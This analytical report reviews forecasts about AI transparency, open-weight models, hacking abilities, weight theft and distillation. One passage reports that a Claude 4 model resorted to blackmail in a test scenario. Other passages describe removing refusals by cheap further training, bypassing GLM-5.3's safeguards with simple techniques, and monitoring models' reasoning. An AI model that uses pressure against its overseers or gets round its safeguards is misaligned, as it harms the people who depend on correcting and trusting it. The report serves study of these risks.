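Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the largest developers on transparency since 2023, which gives broader evidence than anecdotes about single papers. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a company discloses about its flagship model, each worth one point. The indicators cover how the company built the model (including its data, labour and compute), the model itself (including its size, abilities and risks), and what happens after release (including how people use it).

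| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM first with 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell 14. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

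The 17-point fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored a different group of companies. However, companies did cooperate less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

The index is also a poor measure of how much research a company publishes. A company could publish hundreds of papers and still score badly if it revealed little about its flagship model. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models and detailed technical papers.

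### What developers still publish

DeepSeek's papers are the best evidence against the forecast that frontier research would stop being published. In December 2024 the company described the architecture of V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and reported that training had taken 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A month later it published a paper on R1 that explained how it had trained the model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and that included a section on methods that had failed. Moonshot and Alibaba published technical reports on their models in 2025. None of the three companies released its full training data, but competitors learned far more from these papers than from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

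American companies still publish a lot of safety research. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations wrote a paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies also issue system cards for their models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was about 120 pages long and reported that one of them resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. System cards usually reveal much more about how a model behaves than about how its developer trained it.

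OpenAI did publish less, as predicted. It described GPT-3's design in detail in 2020 but withheld the same information about GPT-4 in 2023. Its expectation about safety research was also broadly right. Zhang's broader fear, that other developers would follow OpenAI and end the field's open culture, came partly true, because Google became more secretive but several Chinese companies did not.

### Safety or competition

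It is harder to tell why companies publish less, because they can have commercial and safety motives at the same time. Publishing a new training method that makes models much more capable would help rivals and, by Bostrom's argument, could also make a race more dangerous. A company might hide the method for either reason, so its other decisions are better evidence of its motives.

| Decision | A company concerned with safety | A company concerned with competition |
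|---|---|---|
| It finds a serious fault in its own model. | It publishes the fault, or first warns those who can fix it. | It hides the fault if customers might leave. |
| It invents a safety method that also improves its product. | It shares the method with rivals. | It keeps the method for itself. |
| Trusted outside experts ask for technical details. | It shares them in confidence. | It refuses if they might reach a rival. |
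| It delays a paper. | It publishes once it has studied the risk or prepared safeguards. | It publishes once rivals can no longer gain much from the paper. |

By these standards, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 looks mostly like a safety decision. The company named the misuses it feared, gave outside researchers access to the unreleased model and published the full version after studying the risks. It may also have wanted publicity, as critics suspected, but GPT-2 was not yet a product it needed to protect. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish results that made Gemini look bad seems commercial. A fixed six-month embargo also seems commercial, unless the company uses the time to deal with a specific danger.

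Publishing safety research is weaker evidence of good motives than it seems, because it can attract staff and customers, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety information about their new frontier models. Secrecy isn't always the most profitable choice. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, score much higher on the transparency index than other companies, perhaps because business customers want to know what they are buying. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

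The claim that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing was partly right. Safety was the main stated reason for holding back GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full within nine months. Competition was the more important reason for the lasting secrecy that began with GPT-4. The best available evidence is Sutskever's statement that competition mattered more than safety for GPT-4, which is fairly credible because safety would have been the more flattering reason to emphasize. Internal documents from the time of the decision would be better evidence than a public explanation.

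## Open release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights gives competitors the finished model, whereas a research paper helps them build a similar one, but they still have to pay for the training.

### What a release changes

A company that finds a danger in a closed model can change or shut down the model the same day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Users can also alter the model. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Brief further training on examples of obedient answers usually stops the refusals. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, put the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about $1,200. The developer of a closed model has further defences, such as separate programs that screen requests and the power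 to ban customers, but these don't work on a model that someone runs privately.

The hardware needed to run an open-weight model varies widely. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, so it needs at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such a machine, though a company or a criminal group could rent one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier performance within a year.

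The developer's loss of control also makes these models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Researchers can examine the models' internal workings, which closed developers rarely allow.

### Four expectations

Some people expected open release to end, either because it would prove too dangerous or because laws would stop it. In March 2023 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicted that it would soon be obvious to everyone that open release was foolish. In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that a proposed California law, SB 1047, would cripple open-source development by making developers responsible for what others did with their models.

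Others thought open models would survive but fall far behind. In essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted training clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. He also expected open-source projects to have a much harder time competing, because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

Others expected open models to match or overtake closed ones. In an internal memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg compared AI to operating systems. Companies had once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but open-source Linux was cheaper and easier to modify, and eventually became better too. He expected AI to develop similarly, and Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

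Many people warned that open models would spread dangerous abilities. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about spam, fraud and malware. The warnings became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert recalled that Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

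### Meta opens up and then retreats

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, and offered it only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model had already spread. By mid-March a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions.

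The senators wrote their letter in response to this leak. There is little public evidence that criminals went on to use LLaMA on a large scale. But LLaMA was much weaker than GPT-4, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of releasing a frontier model.

Meta responded by becoming more open. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed all but the very largest companies to use it commercially. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, later compared models by their average score on four tests. Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. SemiAnalysis thinks open models closed this gap only in July 2024, with the version of Llama 3.1 that has 405 billion weights. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

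Zuckerberg published his Linux comparison along with Llama 3.1, at the height of Meta's success with open models. His forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 did not come true. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta launched a new closed model, Muse Spark.

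### OpenAI returns and Chinese developers lead

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and it still did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk. This was a sensible test for an open model, since any user could do the same, but it could not rule out that someone would later find a training method that made the model more dangerous.

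By then Chinese companies had taken the lead among open developers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which changed many people's opinion of Chinese AI, and strong models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai followed. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, compared the year to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals suddenly appeared in the fossil record. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October 2026, Franzen reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index.

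American developers have started to respond. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major US laboratory had resumed releasing open-weight models over the summer, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is still about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Why companies give models away

Large models are expensive to train, but Zuckerberg explained that Meta could give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's phones. If outside developers built on Llama, Meta could use their improvements, which the Google memo had called free labour. These reasons become weaker once a company wants to sell its models or thinks it has a lead worth protecting.

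A company that is behind its competitors has less to lose by releasing its weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that closed models offered only temporary protection against competitors, and that openness helped attract talented people. Chinese developers have another reason to release weights, because foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China can run an open model on their own servers. An open model can also bring Alibaba and Amazon cloud customers, because most users have to rent computers to run it.

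A developer that releases a model's weights can still make some sales. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before anyone else could offer it. Many customers also prefer to pay the developer rather than run the model themselves.

Low prices are the main attraction for users. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla has long advocated open source, but Lambert reached a similar conclusion in Interconnects. He wrote that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. Many people, including him, still pay for the best model.

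Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux has therefore proved partly right. Open models are popular, cheap and close to the frontier, but they have not overtaken closed ones, and Meta is not their leading developer. How long this continues depends on who pays for the next generation of models. Lambert wrote in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-term future of open models is a question of economics more than ability.

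### Danger and law have not ended open release

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so Li's warning about the bill's effects cannot be tested. The Trump administration encouraged open models in its 2025 AI plan, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Mozilla reported that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

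*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified gaps in how the European Union's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice cover open models. The gaps arise because developers lose control of a model after releasing it. For example, a rule that requires a developer to monitor misuse achieves little if the developer cannot see who is using the model.

Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it completed safety work. It then released them. Predictions that danger or law would end open release have not come true, although a serious attack with an open model could still change the politics quickly.

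### How far behind open models are

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Raschka uses an index of general ability that keeps the same scale over time, and Epoch AI has its own general index. Mozilla used data on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

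| Test | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Public tests, 2025 or later | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
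| Private tests, 2025 or later | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that general indexes overstate how well open models perform. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident, and it will then do better on the test than in ordinary use. Closed developers can do this too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

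The hacking estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore six to seven months behind in October, but only four to five months behind when Z.ai released it in August. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

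A clear trend in the gap between open and closed models is hard to find. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. AISI found that the gap on hacking shrank from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, while Epoch AI's average gap for general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

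Mozilla's figures imply that open models will catch up on task length, because the tasks they can complete double in length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is $4.4/5.5 = 0.8$ of a doubling, and open models gain $1/3.9 - 1/5.5 \approx 0.075$ of a doubling each month. At those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin measured the lag with Raschka's look-back method and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so the prediction did not come true.

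Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would struggle to compete has not come true so far either. He was right that the leading companies would keep their methods secret, but Chinese companies published theirs, and American companies accuse some of those Chinese companies of distillation. The figures all leave out unreleased models, so the true gap between open models and the frontier is probably larger.

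### An open match for Mythos

On 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when an open model would match it. The group's average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028 (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*).

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the commentator Tom Uren wrote that open models had matched Mythos by June. He agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that dangerous hacking abilities could no longer be limited to responsible users. But he was too early. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a later Anthropic test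 of taking full control of a program, both models failed every task, while Mythos Preview succeeded at 6%.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic. Vonk gives the results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
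| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 tasks |

Neither difference is large enough to show that Mythos Preview is better. But Mythos Preview scored higher on Epoch AI's hacking index, with 165 to GLM-5.3's 160.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November removed most of the remaining doubt. The model scored higher on Raschka's general index than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model of the Mythos class. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, in three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model could complete the hardest network.

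Sentinel's forecast proved accurate. Its central date was 41 days late if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as the first match, and off by three to four months if GLM-5.3 does. Either model could reasonably count, because the forecasters never defined "Mythos-level". The two-year range was easy to hit, but the error in the central date was small compared with that range.

Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 on Epoch AI's general index by March 2027, a forecast that is not yet due. In a later discussion, it said a chip shortage was the thing most likely to stop Chinese models from staying on trend.

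### Weak safeguards in the strongest open models

How dangerous an open model is depends on its safeguards as well as its ability, and the leading open models have weak safeguards even before anyone removes them. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and gains from making its rival look unsafe. But other evaluators have found similar problems with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with possible military uses, that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

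CAISI's assessment was more mixed. GLM-5.2 helped with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models. Z.ai could evidently build better safeguards if it wanted to, although a determined user could still remove them with further training.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code that repairs a flaw in Firefox before every user has received the update. The researchers had GLM-5.3 study these repairs and identify the flaws. For six recent versions of Firefox, the model then built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000.

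### What attackers and defenders have done

In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month without much visible harm. Later that month there was a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

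Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because finding and reporting a flaw is a success for defenders. Attacks are clearer evidence, and Lambert noted an increase in reported hacks. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, and he took this as a sign that the system was working. He said the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products.

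The warning that open models would spread dangerous abilities has proved correct, since Anthropic, Epoch AI and AISI all found strong hacking abilities in models that anyone can download. Their tests don't measure how many real attackers use such models. Events up to the end of October count against the prediction of a disaster. Lambert pointed out that hackers who find a browser flaw still have to lure people to a malicious website and make use of what they steal.

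Lambert's claim about April cannot be scored, even though no disaster has happened so far. Defenders had about five months between the announcement of Mythos and the spread of GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's partners used the time to search for flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before any of that work. In April, Sentinel put the chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year at 14%. That forecast will be easier to check when the year is over.

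Open models also help defenders. Any organization can use GLM-5.3 to search its own code for flaws without sending the code to another company or waiting for an invitation from Anthropic. Epoch AI's researchers could publish their warning about Firefox because they had a capable model that would carry out the attack. Defenders may benefit more in the long run, because a flaw stays fixed once every user has the repair. In the short run attackers have the advantage, because they need only one flaw and many users install updates late.

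Biological risks are more worrying because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a new virus. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that the risks of open models are generally harder to reduce, even if those models lag behind, and notes that frontier models already show expert-level knowledge of virology. If the current lag holds, open models would have the same knowledge within a year. No publicly known biological attack has involved an open model, but useful evidence about the risk may not appear until after a model's weights have been released and can no longer be withdrawn.

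## Theft and copying of frontier models

Developers of closed models keep their weights and methods secret, so a rival has to build a similar model, steal the weights or methods, or copy the model's behavior. Forecasters expected theft, above all by China, to become one of the main ways frontier AI spread.

### Four kinds of taking

People use the word "theft" for four different things, which benefit the taker in different ways.

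| What happens | What the taker gains | What the taker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the weights. | A complete working model | The knowledge to build the next one |
| An insider takes trade secrets. | Designs and methods that can improve many future models | The compute, data and staff to use them |
| An authorised user leaks the weights. | A complete working model, which everyone else gets too | An advantage over other rivals |
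| A company trains its own model on another's answers (distillation). | Some of the other model's abilities | The weights, the methods and any ability the answers don't reveal |

Stolen weights are valuable immediately but lose value as frontier models improve, whereas a good training method can stay useful for longer. Leaks by authorised users have mostly involved weaker models, such as Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model.

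Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Some companies also distil a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service. They do this without breaking into the rival's computers, and people disagree about whether it is theft or only a breach of contract.

### What forecasters expected

The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the American research institute RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct attacks and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. They also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

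| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
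| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels amount to a forecast that a leading state will probably succeed if it seriously tries to steal a model from a company at level 3. Nevo and colleagues did not predict when a state would try. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, describes a defence that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

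In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought and would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. At the time, he was more worried about losing research secrets than weights, because he expected weights to become decisive only once a model could automate AI research.

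*AI 2027* described a theft of weights in detail. In the scenario, the leading American company reaches security level 3 by mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. Chinese intelligence therefore waits for a better model and steals its weights in February 2027. The company detects the theft and tells the White House, which responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company.

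### How secure the leading companies are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the paper that this was "well below" what they needed to defend against China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

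But Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that no frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or attacks by states that use previously unknown software flaws. It placed both outside the scope of its safeguards.

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so they stole nothing. Three people getting in is a bad sign for a company that should be able to resist ten professionals working for months. But a company can protect its weights much better than its other systems, so the break-in is weak evidence about how secure OpenAI's weights are.

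Companies in a race have a stronger commercial reason to pay for security against model theft than for most other precautions, because theft directly helps their rivals. But strict security slows researchers down immediately, while the theft it guards against may never happen.

### Intruders and insiders

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the company's technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. It also reported that Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo afterwards arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from China.

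The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

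In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted for the benefit of China. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

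The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, with a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm.

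Older accounts that call Ding a convicted spy are therefore out of date. He copied files for almost a year and still had them when he resigned, which supports the claim that a major developer protected its secrets badly. His case does not support the claim that China was behind the theft. Ding also took supercomputing technology, which helps a company train models, rather than model weights.

An insider can also leave for another American company. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential information about its Grok models before joining OpenAI. The lawsuit is weak evidence that OpenAI received any secrets.

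Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights because they have no single location. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that people can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. Employees also legally take ideas to new jobs. When a rival adopts a method, it can be impossible to tell whether the rival stole it, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out independently.

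### How to read the silence about stolen weights

By early December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. How strongly this suggests that the warnings were exaggerated depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Let $q$ be the probability that a state had stolen frontier weights by now, judged before considering the silence, and let $c$ be the probability that the public would have heard about it if so. Given that nobody has confirmed a theft, the probability that one happened is

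$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}.$$

If the starting probability that such a theft occurred is 20%, and 80% of such thefts would have become public, the lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 5%. It lowers it only to about 15% if 30% of them would have become public.

There are good reasons to think $c$ is low. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim who does notice may stay quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. Governments may also stay quiet to protect the sources that told them of a theft. If a state used a stolen model only inside its own agencies, outsiders would struggle to detect it.

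Some evidence suggests that no weights were stolen. In 2026, American officials gave detailed accounts of Chinese companies copying models but did not allege that weights had been stolen, though they had every reason to if they could prove it. The best Chinese models have also stayed months behind the best American ones, which would be odd if their developers had the leaders' weights. Both observations are mainly evidence against a theft that gave Chinese companies the weights. They are much weaker evidence against a theft by an intelligence agency that kept the weights to itself.

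### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is much better documented. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to copy their models this way. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

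| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers and politically safe replies |

Anthropic had high confidence in these attributions. It said that technical data about the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

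In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. He promised to work with AI companies to identify them, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo came a few weeks before Trump's planned visit to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

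Lawfare doubted that the plan would deter China's laboratories. A House committee had advanced a tougher bill the day before. The bill would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the broadest accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, which is weaker than saying the government ordered it.

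None of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China later threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Fudan University's AI governance centre read the April memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models.

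Critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies allege.

The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected to the last proposal because companies would secretly give worse answers to customers they wrongly suspected. The shared threat has encouraged American developers to work together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

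### How much distillation explains

There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place. How much it contributed to Chinese models is far less certain, and this matters for forecasts about China's lag. Anthropic thinks that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with them and supports export controls, which would look ineffective if Chinese companies had progressed so quickly without relying on American models. Just Security also concluded that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

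DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be a small or a large amount of data, depending on the stage of training. If each yielded 5,000 tokens, they would total 750 million, or about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3. But companies use distilled answers mainly in later training, when they teach a model to reason or write code, and this takes much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that. The quality of the examples also matters, but no public figure measures it.

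DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when Nature published their paper on R1. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data may have included text written by AI. Outside researchers have since had success with the training method DeepSeek published, which suggests that the method works without copied reasoning but doesn't show whether DeepSeek used any.

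The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August 2025 or later, after that period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating. Even so, the list is poor evidence about the original R1.

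A similar doubt applies to the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 was leading a web-development ranking in July, so the data could have affected only the last weeks of training. The agencies' list for Moonshot even includes one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

The agencies' claim about cost is better supported. They call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek had already said in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so it would understate the full cost of building such a model even without distillation.

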